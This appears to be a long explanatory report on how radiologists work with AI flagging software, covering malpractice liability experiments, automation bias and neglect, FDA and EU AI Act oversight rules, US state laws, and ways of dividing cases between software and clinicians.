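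The next experiment tested whether it matters if the radiologist first reads the scan without the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old in an emergency department. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous for someone who is bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Half the participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half were told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

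Of the participants who heard about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those who heard about two readings. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, so reading first without the software may remove most of the extra blame. But the radiologist who did this also read twice, so the experiment can't show whether participants were impressed by the independent first judgement or by the extra effort.

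These participants each read a short written case and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to agree on a verdict, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how many radiologists would lose in court. But hospitals, insurers and radiologists base settlements and rules for using software partly on what they guess a jury would do.

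### The pressure to accept flags

A radiologist who rejects a true flag may face a lawsuit, with the flag as evidence. Accepting a false flag sends the patient for a needless test but will rarely lead to a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this difference in legal risk encourages radiologists not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

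Fear of a lawsuit could substantially lower the probability of disease at which a radiologist acts. A radiologist who considers a missed finding as bad as m false alarms should act when that probability is above 1 in (m + 1). For the median radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment, m was 2, so the threshold was one third. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes missing a flagged finding seem as bad as eight false alarms. The threshold for flagged findings then falls to one in nine, or 11%. About that share of flags were correct in the mammography example, so the radiologist would have reason to accept a typical flag without looking at the image.

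Accepting more of the AI's flags can sometimes help patients. If the London readers had been more afraid of lawsuits, they might have upheld some of the correct flags they dismissed, but they would also have upheld more of the false ones. Clinicians are supposed to decide based on what is best for the patient, and these readers would have been deciding partly to protect themselves.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. The chest X-ray experiment found little sign of defensive reporting, but the cases were old and nobody could sue. In the blood-clot study, fear of lawsuits could partly explain why radiologists came to reject fewer flags.

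Reading first without the software gives radiologists some legal protection without requiring them to accept more flags. Bernstein points out that the second reading takes time, which each practice has to weigh against the lower legal risk. Reading first could also harm patients by making radiologists more likely to reject the AI's flags. The veterinary radiologists who answered first seldom changed their minds when the AI disagreed with them.

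### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Elish calls this role a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct reading of an important water level, and the indicator they used instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France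 Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. The plane crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because a software fault made its display indicate that it had delivered no radiation. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of blame when an accident becomes public immediately and the machine has worked as its designers intended.

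A radiologist who dismisses a true flag is exposed to this kind of blame, because the software was right and the mistake appears to be the radiologist's. The comparison with a crumple zone is a good one if the flag depended on something nobody could see, or came with no information about its reliability. It is weaker for ordinary screening, because a radiologist reading mammograms has usually practised the task for years, sees every image and can ask a colleague, and so is far better placed than a pilot in a sudden emergency. The London readers upheld a much larger share of the true flags than of the false ones, so they had real influence over the results.

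Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly proposed or enacted laws, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect. Governments buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, which is harder than making the prediction. The promise of human review still makes a poor algorithm seem safe. When it fails, the vendor and the officials who chose it can blame the employee who was supposed to check it.

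Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match. Green reports that the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green argues that even reliable human checking would let the people who chose a bad system avoid responsibility for choosing it. This argument doesn't depend on his claim that people can't check algorithms, which is too strong for radiology, where clinicians catch many false flags and find cancers that software has missed. Before agencies use an algorithm, he wants them to justify in writing why they need it, provide evidence that any human checking works, and get public approval. A hospital could do something similar by testing, before it buys a flagging program, whether its own clinicians can tell true flags from false ones.

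Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, explaining the decision, treating the patient with dignity, slowing things down, taking responsibility and just keeping a job. To correct errors, a radiologist needs time, earlier images and a sense of how often the software is wrong, but being liable requires none of these. As long as the law lets developers pass liability to whoever makes the final decision, developers have a reason to include a person whether or not that person can do any good. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the person's role and to regulate the person and the software as one system.

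Another criticism is that lawmakers favor human involvement too much. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) contrasts the impulse to involve a person with the evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including health care.

Someone who favours human responsibility can accept most of these criticisms and still want a clinician to decide. Unfair blame is a reason to match responsibility to control. Removing the clinician would remove the scapegoat, but it would also remove the person the patient can question, and it would not by itself make the hospital or developer pay. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law should recognise which arrangements allow people to be effective and assign responsibility accordingly, because many failures are beyond the person's control. On this approach, the radiologist would answer for whether they looked properly and had a sensible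 reason for their decision. The hospital would answer for the threshold, the staffing and the information the radiologist received, and the developer would answer for software that performed worse than promised.

When responsibility is shared among dozens of people, each can blame the others for a failure, and the patient may get no answer from anyone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. It is the best reason to keep a named clinician accountable, even if others also have to pay. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

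Knowing which clinician is accountable does not make up for a missed disease, however. If the programme had been live, the women with cancer whose AI flags the London readers dismissed could have found out who made the decision, but most would surely have preferred an earlier diagnosis.

### What developers answer for

An injured patient may also be able to sue the software's developer. A claim against a radiologist depends on fault, but in many countries manufacturers are liable for defective products even if nobody was careless. But *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers of medical software liable, because someone else makes the final decision. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that it is hard to prove what caused an error when nobody can see how the program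 reached its result.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses both problems. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. The directive covers software, including AI, as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the developer was negligent. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it.

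Also under the directive, a manufacturer is no less liable to the injured person when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A developer therefore can't escape a claim merely by pointing out that a radiologist should have caught the software's mistake, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the radiologist or hospital afterwards.

The directive will help some patients much more than others. If an update makes a program miss cancers it used to find, and a radiologist relying on it misses one too, the patient may have a good claim against the developer. A single missed cancer would not be enough to show a defect, because a program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten when it is working properly. If the software correctly flagged the cancer and the radiologist dismissed it, the product usually has no defect, so the patient is left with a claim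 against the radiologist or the hospital. The directive does not reduce the pressure on radiologists to accept flags.

The position would be different if no clinician made the decision, and some developers of autonomous products accept liability for their errors.

### What patients say they want

Surveys suggest that most people want a doctor involved but don't object to AI itself. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, but 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people preferred human care even when the AI was equally accurate, partly because they worried that it would overlook what was unique about them. They were less resistant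 when AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

This evidence is several years old, and people have since become far more used to AI. People say they want a doctor to make the decision, but in the mock-juror experiments they are harsher on a doctor who decides against the AI and turns out to be wrong. Both attitudes make sense if people expect the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes without ever rejecting its correct findings, which no reviewer can do. Bernstein thinks that patients, like jurors, may expect too much of AI, and that telling them its error rates would help.

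More patients may start to see these disagreements. Bernstein's team has also studied how patients respond when their online mammography records include the AI's report, such as by seeking a second opinion. A woman who learns that the software flagged her mammogram but the radiologist cleared it will want to know why, and only hearing "I saw nothing" again is unlikely to satisfy her.

A better survey would tell respondents what harm review causes and prevents. In the London study, the readers spared 2,307 healthy women a needless recall and overruled correct AI flags on 93 women with cancer. Someone who says that a doctor should always decide might still say so after hearing those figures, but the answer would be better informed.

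## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Much of the law on medical AI assumes that a clinician will judge the software's output, and a few laws allow only a clinician to make certain decisions. These rules rarely require anyone to show that the clinician can tell true flags from false ones.

### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the developer must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

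1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

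The first criterion keeps mammography programs, PANDA and the ECG alerts under device rules because of the input they use, however easily a clinician could check their flags. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis can avoid device rules, but one that gets the findings from the image can't. Sepsis alerts use mostly ordinary records but are still devices, partly because clinicians don't have time to review the basis of an urgent alarm.

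Language models that diagnose from written cases can avoid FDA regulation more easily. The FDA's examples of software it will not regulate include a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, provided it meets the fourth criterion. On this kind of task, software has outperformed doctors by the widest margins, and doctors have often failed to improve on its answers. The exemption therefore depends on review by doctors where the evidence that their review helps is weak.

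FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The 2022 version required exempt software to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The Act hasn't changed, so FDA is choosing not to enforce the device rules and could later decide to enforce them. A doctor given a single recommendation can accept it without having to choose between options.

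Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes a significant shift in FDA's approach, and reports that the next day FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The revision changes little for software that flags findings on images, because such software still fails the first criterion for an exemption.

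### Reviewing a pattern nobody can see

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing information.

One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the woman's records and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctors using it have plenty of time. It still fails FDA's test because the developers don't properly disclose which information it uses, whether they tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced each recommendation.

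Suppose instead that a flag depends on a pattern no clinician can see. The reviewer can't review its basis if that means confirming the finding, but can if it means judging whether the software is reliable enough to justify a scan. FDA's recommendations include material for both kinds of review.

But a doctor who orders a scan only because of such a flag is relying primarily on the software, which the fourth criterion is meant to prevent. Such software should therefore fail that criterion even if it found its pattern in ordinary blood results. FDA similarly lets a program that predicts heart disease avoid device rules if it uses familiar facts such as smoking and blood pressure, but not if it adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

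Software that fails the test is a device, so its manufacturer usually has to satisfy FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. This seems right, because if doctors can't check individual flags, somebody should test a large number of them for accuracy.

The FDA already has a device category that suits some patterns that clinicians cannot see. It covers software that estimates the likelihood of a heart condition from routine measurements such as an ECG. The output is a reason for further testing and does not count as a diagnosis, so nobody expects the doctor to find the sign in the tracing.

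### Device categories that assume a reader

*Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) lists the four categories into which FDA puts most flagging software for radiology. The definitions of these categories leave different work to the clinician.

| Category | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks regions that may be abnormal | Interprets the whole image and judges each mark |
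| Diagnosis | Rates a suspicious finding that the clinician has identified | Finds the lesion and makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and rates them | Reviews the whole image and makes the diagnosis |
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Reads every scan, with or without an alert |

All four belong to class II, the middle of FDA's three risk classes. To sell a new product, the manufacturer normally submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's definitions of these products include the clinician's role, so a company couldn't rely on them for software that issues final results without a clinician.

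For detection and diagnosis software, the evidence often includes a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same past cases with and without the software. Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested Transpara this way in *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (2019). Fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, and with the software their average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. FDA sometimes requires similar evidence outside radiology. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the makers of DeepView, which assesses burns, had to show that users did better with it than without it.

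Reader studies are useful because they measure the clinician and the software together. If readers ignored an excellent program, the study would show no benefit. But these studies compare the clinician using the software only with the clinician alone, so a program can pass even if it would have done better without a reviewer. A rise in average AUC also doesn't show how many of the software's correct flags the readers dismissed. Manufacturers usually also report the software's accuracy on its own, so FDA could often compare the software alone with the clinician using it.

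A reader study may also exaggerate how many of the AI's correct flags radiologists would accept at work, because radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. In the Transpara study, 42% of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening.

Triage software usually doesn't need a reader study. Its manufacturers test how accurately and quickly it raises alerts, on the assumption that a clinician will read every scan anyway.

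### The 2026 attempt to loosen the rules

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt new products in all four categories from the 510(k) requirement. To qualify, a manufacturer would need an earlier clearance for related software and would have to monitor its products after sale, train users and be open about how the products worked. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that regulation is why AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there.

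When FDA considers an exemption, it asks whether users could easily notice harmful changes in a product, by looking or by routine testing, before anyone got hurt. The petition claimed that radiologists could, because they see the image alongside the software's output. FDA rejected this claim and, as Carey reports, replied that nobody may know whether the software's output, the reader's interpretation and the patient's actual condition agree until after a misdiagnosis. For example, the excess flags from Google's software in London were obvious only in the totals.

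The FDA also doubted that an earlier clearance was good evidence of competence. Over several years, it had put every successful application in one product category on hold at some point, for reasons that included poor testing methods or results. Many of these applications came from companies with earlier clearances. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small updates.

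FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. If it had not replied within 180 days, the law would have granted the exemption automatically. The wait for clearance isn't always long. FDA records show that Harrison.ai's own triage program was cleared in March, 95 days after the application arrived, though preparing the evidence also takes time.

Software that generates text may bring a broader change. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a scheme that assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The paper is not yet a rule, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on it. If FDA eventually asks for less evidence when a clinician approves the output, it will need a way to tell whether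 the approval catches errors.

In November, FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives the company closer contact with FDA during development but does not authorize it to sell the software. Anchoring is likely to be strongest when a radiologist reads the software's finished draft before studying the scan.

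### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

Software can also fall into a lower risk class if it leaves more to the clinician. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, software for a critical condition is in class III if it makes the diagnosis, IIb if it guides the clinician's next steps, and IIa if it only informs those steps. The manufacturer still needs clinical evidence that the product works as intended, but no general rule requires a test of how reviewers handle true and false flags.

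An outside body must check the manufacturer's evidence for devices in class IIa and above. This requirement also makes AI software in those classes "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The 2026 amendments kept that status, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person doing this must be able to:

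- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign human review to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who could see that an alert was wrong but had no authority to override it would not meet this requirement.

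Article 14 warns about automation bias but doesn't mention automation neglect. FDA's guidance also discusses only the danger of relying too much on software. Yet the London readers overruled about three quarters of the software's correct flags on interval and next-round cancers. A hospital could train its radiologists to resist automation bias, give them full power to override the software, and still get results like these. Article 14's requirement to understand the system's capabilities could help, if hospitals interpreted it to include knowing how often dismissed flags turn out to be right.

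The Act requires the developer's technical documents to assess the oversight measures, so having a person present is not enough. But it sets no minimum for how well reviewers must perform, and a developer could meet the requirement by describing a clear screen and a working override button.

None of these high-risk requirements applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to August 2, 2028. The same law exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. New copies of an old model are also exempt if the design stays the same. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This may cover older software at some public hospitals, depending on whether the hospitals count as public authorities.

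The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. It can't use this power to limit Article 26, so hospitals would still have to choose suitable reviewers even if developers faced fewer duties.

One related duty already applies to hospitals that use AI. Since February 2025, they have had to address how well their staff understand it. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, so hospitals must now take measures to support staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

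### State laws that reserve a decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

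The ban on adverse decisions seems to let insurers use software to speed up approvals. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, so a clinician's time is better spent on the refusals.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program picked out claims that didn't match its list of approved tests for each condition. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor can't consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so decisions like these should fail California's test, but the law sets no minimum review time, which makes a breach harder to spot.

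Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, is more explicit. An insurer's medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Since September 2025, Texas's SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review every record the AI creates, following the state medical board's standards, and to tell patients that they use it. Fines range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for a knowing one committed for financial gain. By reviewing a record, a doctor can catch an invented symptom or a wrong dose. The review wouldn't necessarily reveal that the doctor had dismissed a correct flag, because the record could describe that decision accurately even though the decision was wrong.

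In California, clinics must tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law, AB 3030, doesn't specify how careful that review must be.

### Which rules ask for evidence

Laws that require a clinician's involvement differ widely in how much evidence they require that it works.

| Rule | What the person must do or be able to do | Evidence about the review |
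|---|---|---|
| Cures Act exemption | Review the basis of the advice | Usability testing in some cases |
| FDA clearance of detection or diagnosis software | Make the final decision | Often a reader study before sale |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Understand and override the software | An assessment of the oversight measures |
| California's SB 1120 | Decide on refusals of care | Periodic review of the software's performance and outcomes |
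| Texas's SB 1188 | Review AI-generated records | None |
| US mammography rules | Interpret every mammogram | A yearly audit of results for each physician |

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, which long predates today's AI, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram. Physicians must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. Clinics must follow up women whose mammograms look suspicious for cancer, compare the biopsy results with the physician's report, and analyse each physician's results at least once a year.

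This audit is better at finding false alarms than missed cancers, because it starts with the women whom the physician thought might have cancer. If the physician dismissed a correct flag, the woman usually isn't in that group. The clinic has to review her earlier images only if it learns that she later developed cancer, and even then it doesn't have to check whether the software flagged them. A clinic that stored the flags could check with little extra work, and could also try to find out what happened to the other women whose flags its physicians dismissed.

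## Dividing cases between software and clinicians

A clinic that checked what happened after its physicians dismissed flags would learn which cases they handle better or worse than the software. It could then use that record to choose who decides each case, instead of having a clinician decide them all. In this approach, called delegation, the software scores every case, and the score determines whether the software decides alone or a clinician decides, with or without seeing the software's output.

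### The cheapest way to decide each case

Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best delegation rule for the radiologists in their chest X-ray experiment. For each score, the rule picks whichever of the three options has the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × expected loss from wrong decisions + cost of the clinician's time

Here m is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. The expected loss counts missed findings, with a false alarm counting as about half of one. The team set the clinician's time at $10 per patient, roughly what it had paid the radiologists, and treated the software's time as free. Readings took about as long with the AI's output as without it, so the team used the same price for both.

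If a missed finding costs $100, a $10 reading is worth buying only if it prevents the equivalent of at least 10 missed findings per 100 patients. Radiologists working without AI made errors equivalent in total to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients, so a reading could seldom improve on the software by 10, and the best rule left almost every case to the software. If a missed finding costs $10,000, a reading has to prevent the equivalent of only one missed finding per 1,000 patients.

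The team's main results are for airspace opacity. When a missed finding was treated as serious enough, the best rule involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of these the radiologist did not see the AI's output. When the software gave a low probability of disease, it was more accurate alone than radiologists, even those who saw its output. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the software, and they did best without seeing its output. Few cases were therefore best handled by a radiologist who saw the output.

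If radiologists were ideal reasoners, there would be no reason to withhold the AI's output from them. If a missed finding costs $10,000, software alone would decide 21% of cases, because an ideal reasoner would reach the same decision anyway, and people with the AI's output would decide the rest. The rule for real radiologists differs because they make mistakes when combining the output with their own reading.

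The best division of cases between the software and radiologists produced fewer errors than radiologists deciding every case, with or without the AI. It also saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, because the software decided about half of the cases for free.

These savings would be hard to reproduce in a hospital, because the rule considers one finding at a time. If the software rules out an opacity with high confidence but has low confidence about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image. The experiment also had too few X-rays with a high predicted probability of a finding to show who should decide those cases.

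### How people handle the cases that remain

Delegation may change how people work, so their accuracy beforehand may not predict their accuracy afterwards. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with members of the public, who judged online whether statements were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment ran in 2024.

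In the first stage, participants saw the AI's probability for every statement, and the team measured how often participants were right at each probability. When a well-calibrated AI gives a probability of 95%, it is right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time, the AI should decide those statements alone. Participants were less accurate than the AI whenever it was confident, so the team's best rule left the confident cases to the AI and gave people the rest.

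Delegation was the most accurate of the five designs compared in the second stage, and showing people the AI's output on the statements they received made no detectable difference. This fits the chest X-ray results. But when people had to decide every statement, they did significantly better with the AI's output than without it, whereas the radiologists had not improved on average. A hospital that must have a clinician decide every case therefore shouldn't assume that hiding the output is best.

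Under delegation, a person who receives a case can infer that the software did not classify it with confidence. Radiologists in breast screening could make the same inference. In Germany's PRAIM study, about 6 in every 1,000 women had cancer. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software did not tag as normal, about 14 in every 1,000 of those women would have had cancer. Radiologists miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, so delegation might help them catch a larger share of cancers, though they might also recall more healthy women.

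Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgements only slightly less precise. The effect could be larger for a radiologist who reads thousands of scans with the same program than for a volunteer who judges a few dozen statements.

The participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement, not because they doubted the AI. The chest X-ray study had suggested the opposite. If overconfidence is the main cause among radiologists too, showing them their own past mistakes should help more than telling them how accurate the software is.

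*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) objects that this way of choosing a rule assumes people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is usually false when they and the AI rely on the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky acknowledge this, but their predictions for all five designs were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. In their experiment, people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The correlation is probably much higher between a radiologist and a program looking at the same X-ray, so the method needs testing on clinicians.

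The benefit of dividing cases may also shrink as AI improves. The team estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best rule would still give people some of the statements but would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

### Learning from past cases when to defer

Computer scientists have studied this problem for years under the name "learning to defer". One well-known example is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google described in 2023. It works in three steps:

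1. A hospital collects past cases for which it has the software's score, the decision of a clinician who had not seen the score, and the correct answer.
2. CoDoC estimates, for each range of scores, whether the software or the clinician was more often right.
3. When a new case arrives, CoDoC accepts the software's answer if the score is in a range where the software did better. Otherwise it passes the case to a clinician.

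For example, the software might be right about 99.8% of cases that score below 10, and clinicians about 99.5%. For scores between 40 and 50, the software might be right 80% of the time and clinicians 90%. CoDoC would leave the first group to the software and send the second to clinicians. CoDoC doesn't need the images or the software's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with purchased software.

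On past mammograms from British screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. But CoDoC's decisions did not affect anyone's care, and the clinicians had read the images without knowing that a program would pass them only some of the cases.

Other systems learn when to defer to a clinician while they learn to diagnose. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained one that takes account of how uncertain its diagnosis is. In a test on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs, it referred 36% of patients to a clinician, while a version without this information needed to refer 69% to reach the same accuracy.

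A later system stages liver scarring from CT scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 74 to 92%. Dividing the cases made sense because the software was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage.

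All these systems depend on a record of how clinicians perform, but once the software keeps the low-scoring cases, clinicians no longer read them and the record for those cases stops growing. The hospital would have to keep sending clinicians a random sample of those cases to tell whether they would now do better than the software.

Delegation also changes how correct flags get lost. If the software scores a mammogram as moderately suspicious and the rule sends it to a radiologist without that score, the radiologist may clear a woman who has cancer without knowing about the score. In flag-and-review, the radiologist would have had to dismiss the flag to clear her. The rule may still find more disease overall, but the hospital should keep the hidden scores so that it can count these cases.

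### Separate roles or teammates

In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, blames automation bias and automation neglect for the poor results when radiologists work with AI. He argues that radiologists and software should mostly work separately, each taking responsibility for different steps or different types of case.

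Rajpurkar co-founded a company that develops radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in how hospitals use it. He acknowledges that the evidence comes from fairly narrow programs. Software that looks for many conditions at once, as his company's does, might work with radiologists in ways that earlier programs couldn't.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, believes that AI and a clinician together are better than either alone. He thinks the studies in which AI alone does best show that clinicians need training in how to use it. But he accepts that software might work without oversight on screening examinations that are almost certainly normal. He wants software that detects disease to present its findings to a person.

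This distinction makes sense because disease is rare in screening, as Nina Kottler of the US radiology company Radiology Partners explains in the same article. In the earlier mammography example, about one in nine of the flagged women had cancer, compared with seven of the 9,440 others, or about one in 1,350. A clinician can therefore prevent hundreds of needless recalls by reviewing the flagged women's mammograms, but can find at most seven more cancers by reading all the others. However, the reviewer may also dismiss cancers that the AI correctly flagged.

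The commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) makes a broader case for AI as a teammate, arguing that AI is good at remembering guidelines and searching large amounts of data, while people supply empathy, judgement in unfamiliar situations and accountability. Its best examples are programs that write clinical notes or prepare records for a meeting about a cancer patient. These save doctors work without giving them a second opinion to weigh, so they fit Rajpurkar's separate roles.

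The commentary's evidence against autonomous diagnosis is weaker. In a Stanford study it cites, a team of the best individual AI agents diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly, while a team of less capable but better-integrated agents diagnosed 77.4% correctly. That is a good reason to test whole systems as well as their parts, but it doesn't show that adding a doctor would help. The commentary also cites research in which experts abandoned correct judgements because the AI disagreed, which is a problem for teamwork between clinicians and AI. The commentary accepts autonomy for simple, low-risk tasks such as reporting normal chest X-rays.

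In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, Alex Moehring, another of the chest X-ray researchers, suggests two ways to improve teamwork between clinicians and software. One is to train people to reason about probabilities, which he admits is hard. The other is to train software to focus on what people overlook, so that its output adds something new. Such a program might be less accurate by itself but more useful to a radiologist.

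### What a radiologist and software find separately

Software and radiologists often find different cancers, which is a good reason to use both on the same case. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a comparison that Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used past mammograms from 42,100 women and counted cancers that doctors diagnosed later as well as those found at screening. The software was an older version of Transpara.

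| Who judged the mammogram | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 46.9% | 97.7% |
| Two radiologists | 51.7% | 97.7% |
| Software alone | 48.6% | 97.8% |
| One radiologist and software | 60.2% | 95.8% |

The software alone did about as well as one radiologist, and the two together found more cancers than a pair of radiologists. Judging by the figures, the combination seems to have counted a woman as recalled if either the radiologist or the software flagged her. If so, both flagged about 35% of the cancers, the software alone flagged another 13%, and the radiologist alone another 12%. A rule that sent each mammogram to only one of them would have to assign them very well to find as many cancers.

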